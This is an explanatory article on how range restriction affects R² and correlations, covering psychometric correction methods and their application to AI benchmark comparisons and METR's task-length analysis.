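# Range restriction and variance explained in claims about AI capability and safety trends

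## What R² measures and why it depends on the spread of the data

R², or variance explained, is the share of the variation in an outcome, within one dataset, that a fitted model accounts for. For an ordinary straight-line fit, it ranges from 0 to 1. People often cite R² or the related correlation coefficient when arguing about trends in artificial intelligence, such as whether longer tasks are harder for AI models, whether different tests measure one general ability, whether computing power predicts what a model can do, or whether larger models are safer. They usually treat a high R² as evidence for the trend and a low one as evidence against it. Both conclusions can be wrong, because R² depends on the spread of the data as well as on the relationship being studied.

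Suppose two analysts each fit a straight line to predict models' scores on a programming test from their general capability. The first uses 40 models from several years, ranging from weak to excellent, and gets an R² of 0.64. The second uses 40 recent models of nearly equal capability and gets 0.10. Apart from sampling error, the two lines have the same slope, and the points scatter equally far from each. The R² values differ only because the standard deviation of capability is four times as large in the first sample. But the first analyst concludes that capability largely determines how well a model programs, and the second concludes that it hardly matters.

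The programming test in this invented case is a benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a standardised test of an AI system's performance on specific tasks. The second analyst's sample consists of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest measured capability when they came out. Both analysts could measure general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates statistically from many benchmarks (41 by mid-2026). Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

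### The basic statistics

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units and gives a typical distance from the mean. Suppose the first analyst's models have a standard deviation of 10 ECI points and their test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The slope of the fitted line is how much the fitted outcome changes when the predictor increases by one unit, which here is 0.8 percentage points of test score per ECI point. The residual standard deviation is the typical distance of the data points from the line, in the outcome's units. Here it is 6 percentage points, so predictions of a model's score from its ECI are typically off by about that much.

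Correlation (r) measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from -1 to 1. After each variable is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, r is the average across cases of the product of the two values. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the variables' ranks (*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, 2020). It detects any consistent rise, straight or curved, and a single outlier affects it less.

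*Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (Shalizi, 2012) gives two common definitions of R². One is the squared correlation between a model's predictions and the actual values. The other is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the actual values. The two agree for a least-squares linear fit, and with a single predictor both equal r².

The word "explained" suggests causation, which neither definition of R² measures. Shalizi fitted a smooth curve to daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000, using only the calendar date as a predictor, and got an R² of 0.35 by the first definition and 0.33 by the second, although the date does not cause deaths. A model using air pollution and temperature, which are at least plausible causes, reached only 0.27. Shalizi prefers to describe R² as the share of variance that the predictions retain. That reading is also safer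 for AI data, where a predictor such as a capability index is itself a summary of other test results.

### The identity behind the two analysts' results

Assume that the true relationship is a straight line with random scatter around it:

y = a + bx + noise

Here x is the predictor, y the outcome and b the slope, and the noise has the same variance everywhere and no correlation with x. The constant a shifts every value equally, so it adds nothing to the variance. Multiplying x by b multiplies its variance by b². The predictions a + bx therefore have variance b²Var(x). Since the noise is unrelated to x, its variance simply adds to that of the predictions:

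Var(y) = b²Var(x) + Var(noise)

R² is the first term on the right divided by the whole:

R² = b²Var(x) / (b²Var(x) + Var(noise))

The remaining share, 1 - R², is Var(noise) divided by the same total. Dividing one share by the other cancels the total and leaves a simpler expression:

R² / (1 - R²) = b²Var(x) / Var(noise)

With the slope b and the noise fixed, the ratio of explained to unexplained variance, R²/(1 − R²), grows with the square of the predictor's standard deviation. R² therefore approaches 0 as that standard deviation shrinks towards zero, and approaches 1 as it grows without limit. Shalizi concludes that R² can take any value between 0 and 1 while the relationship between x and y stays the same and x predicts y with the same precision.

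A wider spread of x raises R², while more noise lowers it. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* simulates data from the line y = 2 + 1.2x, with x running from 1 to 10, and raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 20. By the identity, R² should fall from about 0.98 to about 0.02, although the straight-line model is correct in every run. Predictions get worse in that simulation. If the spread of x shrinks instead, R² also falls, but the typical prediction error stays the same. A reader cannot tell from R² alone which of the two has happened.

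### Halving and quartering the spread

In the first analyst's data, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 × 10 = 8 percentage points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 64 and 36, so R² is 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. Halving the spread of capability cuts the variance of the predictions to 16 but leaves the noise variance at 36, so R² falls to 16/52, or about 0.31. Quartering the original spread gives 4/40, or 0.10, which is the second analyst's R².

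| Standard deviation of capability (ECI points) | Standard deviation of test scores | R² | r | True slope | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.1 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 6 |

R² compares the line's errors with the errors from always guessing the average score, as the second column shows. In the narrowest sample, guessing the average would typically miss by 6.3 points, and using the line would miss by 6. The line barely improves on the average because capability varies so little in that sample. Using ranks doesn't solve the problem. If capability and scores are normally distributed in each sample, Spearman's correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.54 to 0.30 over the last three rows, close to the decline in r.

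Range restriction means that the sample has a smaller spread than the population or span of interest, as it does here. The spread ratio (U) measures the size of the restriction. It is the predictor's standard deviation in the wide group divided by its standard deviation in the narrow sample. Restriction divides R²/(1 - R²) by U². The second analyst's U is 4, so their R²/(1 - R²) is one sixteenth of the first analyst's.

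Real data show much the same pattern. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses a dataset of 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The scores correlate at 0.66. Keeping only people with an SAT score above 1200, as an elite college might, roughly halves the standard deviation of SAT scores (U is 1.95), and the correlation drops to 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the identity predicts. Psychometricians reverse this calculation to estimate the wide-range correlation from the narrow one, using formulas that date back to Karl Pearson in 1903.

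Researchers sometimes mistake the effect of a restricted range for a real finding. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) describes a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size correlated with body mass index at 0.85. The researchers split the patients into bands of body mass index, found a weak or missing correlation in the middle bands, and concluded that measuring the waist was particularly important for those patients. Bland and Altman split measurements from a different group of people, with an overall correlation of 0.82, into bands as well, and found a smaller correlation in every band than in the whole group. Splitting the data had weakened the correlations, while the fitted line would be the same in each band apart from random variation.

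Looking only at the top of an AI leaderboard narrows the spread of the data too. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models from ten labs on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The fitted line rises 0.513 GPQA points per SWE-bench point, with a correlation of 0.72 (an R² of 0.52) and a residual standard deviation of 8.2 points. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 17 points in the SWE-bench scores. The top five models on SWE-bench lie within 1.3 points of one another, so their standard deviation can't exceed about 0.7. Over that spread, a line with the same slope and noise would account for about 0.2 per cent of the variance in GPQA scores. The five models still span 9.1 points on GPQA, and nearly all of that difference must come from something other than the shared trend. (An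 R² computed from five models would be mostly luck; for two unrelated, normally distributed variables it averages 0.25.) Amin's panel is small and rests largely on scores reported by the labs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But someone who looked only at the top models would see no link between the two skills even if the same trend held there.

A narrow spread can explain a low correlation, but it doesn't show that the measurements are accurate. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* attributes the poor correlation between its sensor's blood-oxygen readings and those of a reference device to range restriction. After exercise, the reference readings of the healthy young volunteers had a standard deviation of only 0.88 percentage points, while heart rates ranged over 77 beats per minute. The narrow spread in blood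 oxygen accounts for the low correlation, but the sensor's accuracy depends on the size of its errors in percentage points.

### Wide samples and samples of extremes

Range enhancement is the reverse case, where a sample with a wider spread than the range of interest raises the correlation. In the top row of the table, doubling the first analyst's spread raises R² from 0.64 to 0.88 without making predictions more accurate.

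Leaving out the middle of a sample also widens its spread, and psychologists have long done this on purpose. In 1900, Alfred Binet gave a battery of mental tests to the five most and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) mention this early case in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, their review of the practice. If the first analyst kept only the top and bottom quarters of a normally distributed range of capability, the standard deviation would rise by 36 per cent and R² from 0.64 to 0.77. A correlation of 0.5 would become 0.62. In 51,000 simulated datasets, Preacher and colleagues found the most inflation at middling correlations and hardly any near 0 or 1. They advise researchers who want a standardised measure of strength to use data from the full range, or else to report the raw slope, which sampling the extremes leaves unbiased. In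 *Extreme Groups Designs*, Preacher (2015) points out that with the middle missing, nobody can check whether the relationship is linear there. An AI comparison between a few small old models and the latest flagships, with nothing in between, has the same problem.

A single case far from the rest can sometimes raise a correlation substantially. Developers of machine translation use automatic metrics to score translations and judge each metric by its correlation with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examines an English–German comparison that contained one system far from the rest. Every metric correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.97 when that system was included. Removing both of the comparison's outlying systems revealed differences between the metrics, and two newer ones usually did much better than BLEU, the old standard. An outlying case has to lie near the trend line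 to raise the correlation. In the Gujarati–English comparison, most metrics gave an outlying system too high a score, and removing it raised the correlation.

Widening a sample can also bring in other causes. Bland and Altman note that the correlation between height and weight among schoolchildren increases with the range of ages in the sample. The same widening can produce a correlation between shoe size and spelling ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. The straight-line identity doesn't apply to such cases, because it assumes a single fixed relationship.

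No single one of these R² values is correct for every purpose. Bland and Altman treat correlation as a joint property of the variables and the population. For a buyer choosing among this month's leading models, which span a narrow range, an R² of 0.10 fairly describes how little the capability index helps tell them apart. The same narrow sample is range-restricted for someone studying five years of progress, because that person is interested in a wider range of models.

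### When the identity holds

The calculation assumes that the relationship is linear, that the noise is equally large all along the line, and that cases were selected only on the predictor. Each of these assumptions can fail in AI data.

On most benchmarks, the relationship between capability and score isn't a straight line if the range is wide enough, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark as a function of ECI. The curve's steepness is proportional to p(1 - p), where p is the expected score as a fraction, so at 95 per cent it is less than a fifth of what it is at 50 per cent. R² can therefore be low for a group of frontier models near the top of a test both because they differ little in capability and because the curve has flattened. The flattening is a change in the relationship itself and is visible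 in the slope.

Widening the range may not raise R² if the relationship changes direction. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, illustrates range restriction with age and athletic performance. A study of college students alone would find little effect of age, although toddlers and people in their eighties both run more slowly than healthy twenty-year-olds. The example shows why narrow samples can mislead. But because speed rises and then falls with age, a straight line fitted to all ages could be nearly flat, and its R² would then also be low.

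R² can also fall because the noise is larger in the restricted range. If developers of frontier models specialise more than others, for example, scores might scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 9 points at the top of the range instead of 6. A frontier sample with half the full spread would then have an R² of 0.16, rather than the 0.31 that the identity gives for constant noise. Part of the fall from 0.64 would come from less accurate predictions. Comparing the residual standard deviations of the wide and narrow samples would reveal this. Their R² values alone would not, because R² falls both when errors grow and when the spread narrows.

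The selection condition is the easiest to break without noticing. In the SAT example, the cut-off depended only on the SAT score, so people at each remaining score stayed in even if they had done unusually well or badly on the ACT. Admissions committees consider more than test scores. As Small explains, a student who gets in despite low scores probably has some other strength, so the low scorers who are admitted differ from low scorers in general. In Small's simulations, this kind of selection and badly weighted admissions criteria produced spuriously low and even negative correlations between an admissions variable and later performance. A related problem is choosing cases by their outcomes, which distorts the slope as well as R².

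### What a narrow range costs

So far the narrow sample has looked like a victim of an awkward statistic. It is also a poorer source of information. With n data points, the standard error of the estimated slope, its typical error from sampling luck, is approximately

residual standard deviation / (standard deviation of x × √n)

The spread of x is in the denominator of the slope's standard error, so halving the spread doubles the error. With 40 models and a true slope of 0.8, the first analyst has a standard error of 0.095, and an estimate equal to the true value would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.99. At half the spread, the interval would be 0.42 to 1.18. The second analyst, with a quarter of the spread, would get 0.04 to 1.56, which is consistent with almost no relationship and with one nearly twice as steep as the true one. To match the first analyst's precision, the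 second would need 16 times as many models, or 640, and there aren't that many frontier models.

The same relationship explains the appeal of sampling extreme groups. For a fixed number of cases, a wider spread gives a more precise slope and a better chance of detecting a linear trend, which Preacher counts among the few clear benefits of the design. A researcher who can test only 40 models has good reason to choose very different ones, provided they report the result as a slope and can safely assume the relationship is linear.

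The loss of precision and the fall in R² are closely connected because the squared ratio of the slope to its standard error is approximately n × R²/(1 - R²), the quantity from the identity multiplied by the number of cases. A reader can therefore estimate the standard error from R², the slope and the sample size. For Amin's 34 models, the correlation of 0.72 and slope of 0.513 imply a standard error of about 0.09. Amin gives the slope as 0.513 ± 0.08 and labels the margin a 95 per cent confidence interval, but 0.08 is close to a single standard error. The 95 per cent margin should be about 0.18, which gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.69. A panel of the same size with half the spread in programming scores would double the margin to about 0.36.

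## Psychometric corrections for range restriction

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and other mental traits, encountered range restriction as a practical problem in selection. For example, a medical school wants to know whether its entrance test identifies people who will do well. The correlation between test scores and a later outcome, such as grades, is called the test's predictive validity. The school needs this correlation for all applicants, since it uses the test to choose among them, but can calculate it only for the students it admitted, because rejected applicants never get grades. The admitted students have a narrower range of scores, so the correlation among them is usually lower.

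Many researchers have nevertheless treated the correlation among admitted students as the validity of the test. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called this a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century earlier. An examination can be good at choosing students from a varied group of applicants and still be poor at ranking the ones it chose. The fallacy most harms highly selective schools, because it makes their tests look worst. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that some researchers recognise the fallacy but feel uneasy about using a formula to raise a correlation, which Burt's text calls "armchair magnification".

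### Correcting for direct selection

Direct selection means choosing cases on the predictor itself, for example by admitting everyone above a cut-off on the test. The standard correction for it is known as Case 2, after its place in a 1949 textbook by the American psychologist Robert Thorndike. It follows from the rule that widening the predictor's spread by a factor U multiplies R²/(1 - R²) by U², if the slope and noise stay the same. Solving for the correlation in the wide group gives

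r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² - 1))

where r is the correlation in the selected sample and r_c is the corrected value. In the earlier example of models' scores on a programming test, halving the spread of capability reduced the correlation from 0.80 to 0.555. Putting r = 0.555 and U = 2 into the formula gives 1.11/√1.924, which returns 0.80.

The formula uses the correlation in the sample and the predictor's standard deviation in both groups. It doesn't require outcomes for the rejected applicants, but it relies on assumptions about them. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) lists two that also applied to the R² identity, namely that the relationship is a straight line and that scatter around the line is equal everywhere. In the earlier example where scores scattered more widely among frontier models, Case 2 would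 raise their R² from 0.16 to only 0.44, compared with 0.64 across all models.

Correction also magnifies sampling error. The second analyst in the earlier example had 40 models with a quarter of the full spread and measured a correlation of 0.32, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from just above 0 to 0.57. With U = 4, Case 2 raises the correlation to 0.80, but the corrected interval runs from 0.02 to 0.94. The first analyst, who measured a correlation of 0.80 directly in 40 models with the full spread, would have an interval from 0.65 to 0.89.

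For small correlations, the formula multiplies the sampling error by nearly U. The effect weakens as r grows, because no correlation can exceed 1, and for r = 0.555 and U = 2 the interval doesn't widen. But a corrected correlation is always less certain than one of the same size measured over the full range with the same number of cases. Its standard error is roughly r_c/r times as large, which is 2.5 times for the second analyst. That ratio assumes U is known exactly, so it understates the uncertainty when U is estimated. And because the formula turns a correlation of 0 into 0, it can't strengthen weak evidence that a relationship exists.

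*Predictive validities* (Schonemann and Heene, 2009) criticises an official report on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to American graduate schools. For one biology department with 15 students, the report predicted graduate grades from undergraduate grades and two GRE scores. The best weighted combination of the three correlated with graduate grades at 0.363, which the report corrected to 0.84, raising R² from 0.13 to 0.71. Three predictors unrelated to graduate grades would give an average R² of 0.21 in a sample of 15, so the uncorrected result was no better than chance.

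### Selection on a combination of traits

In Small's admissions simulations, 100,000 students differed in GRE score (x) and research experience (y). The two traits were independent of each other and contributed equally to performance in graduate school:

performance = √(1 + xy) + noise

The noise accounted for half of the variance in performance. Small then admitted 23 per cent of the students under different rules. An accurate rule chose the students with the highest product xy. A less accurate one added the two traits but counted the GRE score double.

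| Students | GRE and performance | Experience and performance | GRE and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Admitted by the accurate rule | 0.22 | 0.21 | -0.53 |
| Admitted with GRE counted double | 0.03 | 0.43 | -0.54 |
| Lower half of those admitted with GRE counted double | -0.30 | 0.36 | -0.95 |

Under either rule, low GRE scorers needed a lot of research experience to get in, so the two traits became negatively correlated among admitted students, and each partly hid the other's effect. When the rule gave the GRE too much weight, many high scorers performed poorly because they had little experience. In the lower half of the admitted group, higher GRE scores went with worse performance, even though a higher score meant better expected performance at any given level of experience.

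In the simulation, the GRE's near-zero correlation with performance was a sign that the department had given it too much weight and should have weighted the traits equally. A department that studied only its own students might conclude instead that it should drop the GRE and select on experience. When Small required students to pass a separate, equally strict cut-off on each trait instead of weighting the traits, the traits stayed uncorrelated and the GRE's correlation with performance fell only to 0.36.

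Case 2 can't correct such results. It multiplies the observed correlation by a positive number, so a correlation of -0.30 stays negative whatever the value of U. A correction has to account for the variable that actually determined who was selected.

### Correcting for indirect selection

Indirect selection means choosing cases by a variable other than the predictor but related to it. Suppose a company wants to know how well a programming benchmark (x) predicts models' success on its own tasks (y). It tries only the models in the top half of a public leaderboard (z). Across all models on the leaderboard, the three variables are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.50. Among the models the company tries, the correlation between x and y is 0.41. If the company had instead chosen the top half on the benchmark itself, the correlation would have been 0.33.

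Thorndike's Case 3 handles this situation. With k standing for U_z² - 1, where U_z is the spread ratio of the selection variable, the formula is

r_c = (r_xy + r_zx r_zy k) / (√(1 + r_zx² k) × √(1 + r_zy² k))

All three correlations on the right side of the formula come from the selected sample. The second term in the numerator adds back the part of the relationship that selection removed, so Case 3 can change a correlation's sign. In the company's sample, r_zx and r_zy are both 0.33 and U_z is 1.66, so the corrected correlation is 0.50.

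Case 2 would give the wrong answer here, whichever spread ratio the company used. Selecting on the leaderboard narrows the benchmark scores only slightly, by a ratio of 1.09, and Case 2 with that ratio gives 0.44, which is too low. With the leaderboard's own ratio of 1.66, it gives 0.59, which is too high.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated admissions. A test correlated with later success at 0.60 and school grades at 0.20, and the school admitted the applicants with the highest sum of the two. When it admitted 30 per cent of 1,000 applicants, the Case 3 estimates were right on average, with a typical error of 0.04. At 10 per cent they were still nearly right on average, but the typical error was 0.10. Having fewer students raises the error by a factor of about 1.7, and the rest of the increase comes from extrapolating further. The Case 2 estimates were too low by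 an average of 0.07 at 30 per cent and 0.14 at 10 per cent, even after an adjustment for the negative correlation between test scores and grades.

Case 3 requires a record of the selection variable, which often doesn't exist. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, give examples where selection depends on recommendation letters, subjective judgements or people's own decisions to apply. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of direct and indirect range restriction for meta-analysis methods and findings*, proposed a method for such cases, and this method is now usually called Case 4. In place of the missing record, it assumes that whatever determined selection affects the outcome only through the trait that the predictor measures.

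Case 4 relies on the fact that measurement error doesn't narrow along with the trait. Suppose test scores have a variance of 100 among applicants, of which 80 reflects real differences in ability and 20 is measurement error. Among the people hired, the variance is 49. If 20 of that is still error, the variance in ability has fallen from 80 to 29. The spread ratio is therefore 1.66 for ability but only 1.43 for test scores. Case 4 first corrects the observed correlation for measurement error, then applies the Case 2 formula with the larger ratio.

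Case 4 needs no data on the selection variable, but it needs the reliability of both measures, which is the share of their variance that isn't error. Its assumption fails if an employer also hired for a trait such as diligence, which improves job performance without affecting scores on an ability test. Le and Schmidt calculated the resulting errors for 648 combinations of conditions. In the worst combination, the correlation between the basis for selection and the outcome was 1.5 times what the assumption implies. They conclude that Case 4 is biased when its assumption fails but is still generally more accurate than Case 2.

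If selection used several recorded variables, researchers can apply a multivariate correction named after Karl Pearson and the statistician D. N. Lawley. It extends the single-predictor identity for the variance of the outcome. Let b be the list of slopes from a regression of the outcome on all the selection variables in the selected sample, and V the table of those variables' variances and covariances in the whole group. Then, for the whole group,

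Var(y) = bᵀVb + Var(noise)

and the covariances between the predictors and the outcome are Vb. The corrected correlations follow from these. The method needs V for everyone who could have been selected, as well as straight-line relationships and constant scatter. It fails if an important selection variable is missing from the table.

Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, used this correction for German medical students, whose universities select on both school grades and an admission test. The correlation between one test, the TMS, and results in the first state medical examination rose in magnitude from 0.18 to 0.26. Case 2, which ignores the selection on grades, would have given about 0.21. For another test, the HAM-Nat, the correlation rose only from 0.46 to 0.48. The enrolled students'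 HAM-Nat scores were slightly more spread out than those of all test-takers, so there was little to correct. Jaehn and colleagues report the raw and corrected values together, so readers can see how much of each result comes from the correction.

Another approach treats the rejected applicants' outcomes as missing data and fills them in repeatedly from a statistical model fitted to the admitted applicants' data. It works only if the chance that an outcome is missing depends on variables in the model and not on the outcome itself. For continuous outcomes, Zimmermann and colleagues found it about as accurate as Case 3. Pfaffel and colleagues found it more accurate than Thorndike's formulas when the outcome has only two values, such as graduating or not. The second finding is relevant to AI benchmarks on which an AI model either passes or fails each task.

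Researchers can rarely check a correction against the true correlation, because that requires outcomes for people who would normally be rejected. Zimmermann and colleagues describe one exception, a study of learner drivers in which people who had failed the theory test could also take the practical test. A missing-data method applied to an artificially restricted part of the data gave an estimate close to the correlation in the full group.

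### The dispute over overcorrection

All of these methods depend on a spread ratio, and disagreement over its size has changed the best-known results in personnel selection. In a widely cited 1998 summary, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests for predicting job performance at 0.51, after correcting for range restriction and for errors in the performance ratings. They gave the same estimate for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions.

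Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that many of these validity estimates were too high. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), they set the old estimates beside their revised ones, which are 0.31 for cognitive tests and 0.42 for structured interviews. The variance explained, which is the square of the validity, falls from 26 per cent for both methods to about 10 per cent for cognitive tests and 18 per cent for interviews. Newer data account for some of the changes across the whole list of selection methods, but much of the drop comes from the treatment of range restriction.

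Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas but object to the U values that people put into them. Most studies in a meta-analysis don't report U, so researchers had usually taken the average from those that did and applied that average to every study. The studies that report U are mostly predictive, meaning that they test applicants and later measure the performance of those who got the job. If the employer hired on the test, the restriction can be severe. But about 80 per cent of the studies are concurrent, meaning that they test people who already have the job. The employer hired those people on some other basis, so their scores on the new test are usually only a little restricted. Correcting them with a U from predictive studies is the same kind of mistake as using the leaderboard's ratio for the benchmark, which turned 0.41 into 0.59. Where Sackett and colleagues saw no sound basis for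 estimating U, they made no correction, a policy they call the "principle of conservative estimation".

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that severe indirect restriction is more plausible than Sackett and colleagues allow. They argue that the employer's original basis for hiring could correlate as highly as 0.90 with the new test, and that hiring 30 per cent of applicants or fewer isn't extreme. They also think that Sackett and colleagues underestimated the effect of restriction by relying on Case 4. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that leaving a study uncorrected amounts to assuming that U is exactly 1. They put the average U at around 1.4 for cognitive tests and 1.1 for personality measures. When the applicants' spread is unknown, they would use the spread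 in the national workforce, reduced somewhat because applicants for any one job are more alike.

In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues replied to Oh and colleagues that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that the situations Oh and colleagues describe are possible but uncommon. In their reply to other commentaries, they cite a 1984 meta-analysis of raw validities for cognitive tests. The average validity was 0.34 in concurrent studies and 0.26 in predictive studies where the employer had used the test for hiring. If restriction alone caused that gap, the spread of scores would be about 1.3 times as large in the concurrent studies. The gap supports the claim that a single U doesn't fit both designs, but it doesn't show that concurrent studies are free of restriction.

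The same reply shows how far estimates of U can differ even for one test. Hunter analysed studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, used by the US Employment Service, but lacked the applicants' standard deviation. Hunter substituted the standard deviation of workers pooled from many jobs, which was 50 per cent larger than in the average study. Sackett and colleagues repeated the procedure on newer studies covering about 38,000 people, subtracted 10 per cent because applicants for a single job vary less than the workforce, and got a standard deviation only 6 per cent larger. With a raw correlation of 0.25, a U of 1.5 gives a corrected value of 0.36 and a U of 1.06 gives 0.26, so the corrected R² is nearly twice as high with the larger U.

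Later studies mostly favour smaller corrections, at least for recent data. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike over time, which they attribute to rising education. As a result, corrections based on national norms are now too large, and those based on occupational applicant pools are minimal in about 75 per cent of cases. Fine (2025) compared employees with applicants whose range was not restricted, using the same test and performance measure at two financial institutions, and found no significant difference in validity. This evidence is direct, but it comes from one test in one industry.

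Some critics object to correction itself. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, considers any use of corrected validities in selection dubious. Sackett and colleagues summarise the argument as follows: restriction exists in the real world, so a corrected figure describes a situation that does not exist. They reply that an employer choosing among applicants needs to know how well the test works among applicants. This seems right when the applicant pool is known. Otherwise, the uncorrected validity is better read as a probable lower limit than as an estimate.

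### Which population of models or tasks?

An employer can in principle list everyone who applied for a job, but people who study AI rarely have an equivalent list. The reference population for a sample of frontier models could be every model released in the past three years, every model that a customer can use today, or the models that developers will release next year. These groups have different spreads and therefore different values of U. A correlation of 0.555 in a frontier sample corrects to 0.80 if the population's spread is twice the sample's, and to 0.94 if it is four times the sample's. An analyst could raise the figure further by including more obsolete models in the population.

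Counting near-duplicates as separate models has the opposite effect. Suppose a list of 40 models has a standard deviation of 10 capability points, and someone adds 120 slightly modified copies of a model that sits exactly at the average. The standard deviation falls to 5, although the range of capability is unchanged. The corrected correlation therefore depends on whether we define those copies as 120 models or one. The problem is worse for tasks, because nobody has a list of all programming tasks from which to sample a benchmark. The benchmark's designers decide how many short and long tasks to include, and this determines the spread.

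The corrections work when the population is an actual list. For example, an evaluator might have benchmark scores for all 200 models in a company's catalogue but only enough money for expert ratings of 40. If the evaluator picks the top 40 on the benchmark, the selection is direct and U is known, so the evaluator can use Case 2 to estimate the correlation between benchmark scores and ratings across the catalogue. If the choice depends on several benchmarks, the evaluator can keep all the scores and use the multivariate method.

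The assumptions still need checking, especially near the top of a benchmark's scale. Schonemann and Heene cite a 1960 study of test scores in which errors shrank towards the top of a high-ability group but grew with ability in a low-ability group, apparently because the test had a ceiling and a floor. Benchmarks also have ceilings and floors. A ceiling flattens the slope as well as reducing noise. Less noise raises the corrected value and a flatter slope lowers it, so the net result could be too high or too low.

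Developers' decisions about which models to release are harder to correct for. Outsiders seldom have a record of the reasons, so they usually can't use Case 3. Case 4 assumes that those reasons affect the outcome only through the predictor. That assumption is false if a developer holds back models that do badly on safety tests and an outsider then correlates capability with safety among the released models.

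AI evaluators can avoid range restriction by sampling at random, which employers and universities seldom do. Schonemann and Heene suggest that universities could admit a random sample of applicants and measure the validity of the scores directly, but a university would have to turn away stronger applicants to do this. The evaluator with the catalogue could choose the 40 models at random. Apart from sampling error, their spread would match the catalogue's and the correlation would need no correction.

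The Case 2 formula lowers the correlation when the sample is spread more widely than the population of interest, because U is then below 1. For the first analyst's correlation of 0.80 and a group of models with a quarter of the spread, U is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.32, as the second analyst found. Correcting downwards is usually safer than correcting upwards, because the wide sample contains outcomes across the whole range and the evaluator can check whether the relationship is linear and the scatter is constant.

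## Task length and AI success: the dispute over METR's R²

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by their time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour should, by METR's estimate, succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This is a useful measure of capability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's original study reported an R² of 0.83 for that relationship. When readers removed the shortest tasks from the data, R² fell to about 0.5, although the fitted line barely changed.

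### The three task sets and the original fit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combines 170 tasks from three sets. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. The 97 tasks from HCAST take between 1 minute and 30 hours, from easy ones such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia to hard ones such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems, all rated at 8 hours.

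For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of the HCAST tasks. It then ran 16 models from 2019 to 2025 on the tasks, usually eight times each, and averaged the success rates across models. The fitted line was

average success = 0.66 - 0.07 × log₂(length in minutes)

The line predicts 66 per cent success on a one-minute task and 7 percentage points less with each doubling of length, which gives 38 per cent at 16 minutes. METR uses this line to check that human time is a reasonable guide to difficulty for models. It calculates time horizons from a separate S-shaped logistic curve fitted to each model's successes and failures.

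Readers later refitted the line to parts of METR's public data:

| Tasks in the fit | Number | Human time | R² | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sets | 170 | 1 second to 30 hours | 0.83 | -0.072 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 104 | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.51 | -0.076 |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.48 | -0.077 |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | 0.27 | not reported |
| RE-Bench | 7 | about 8 hours | 0.01 | not reported |

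### The objection and METR's reply

The refit without SWAA came out of an argument over *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post by a critic who writes as shash42. The critic argued that the line looks good only for the SWAA tasks, and expected the best line for tasks longer than a minute to be almost vertical, with a very low R². A commenter had the AI model Claude rerun METR's public code without SWAA and found an R² of 0.51 and nearly the same slope. Spearman's rank correlation also weakened, from -0.90 to -0.71, so using ranks made little difference.

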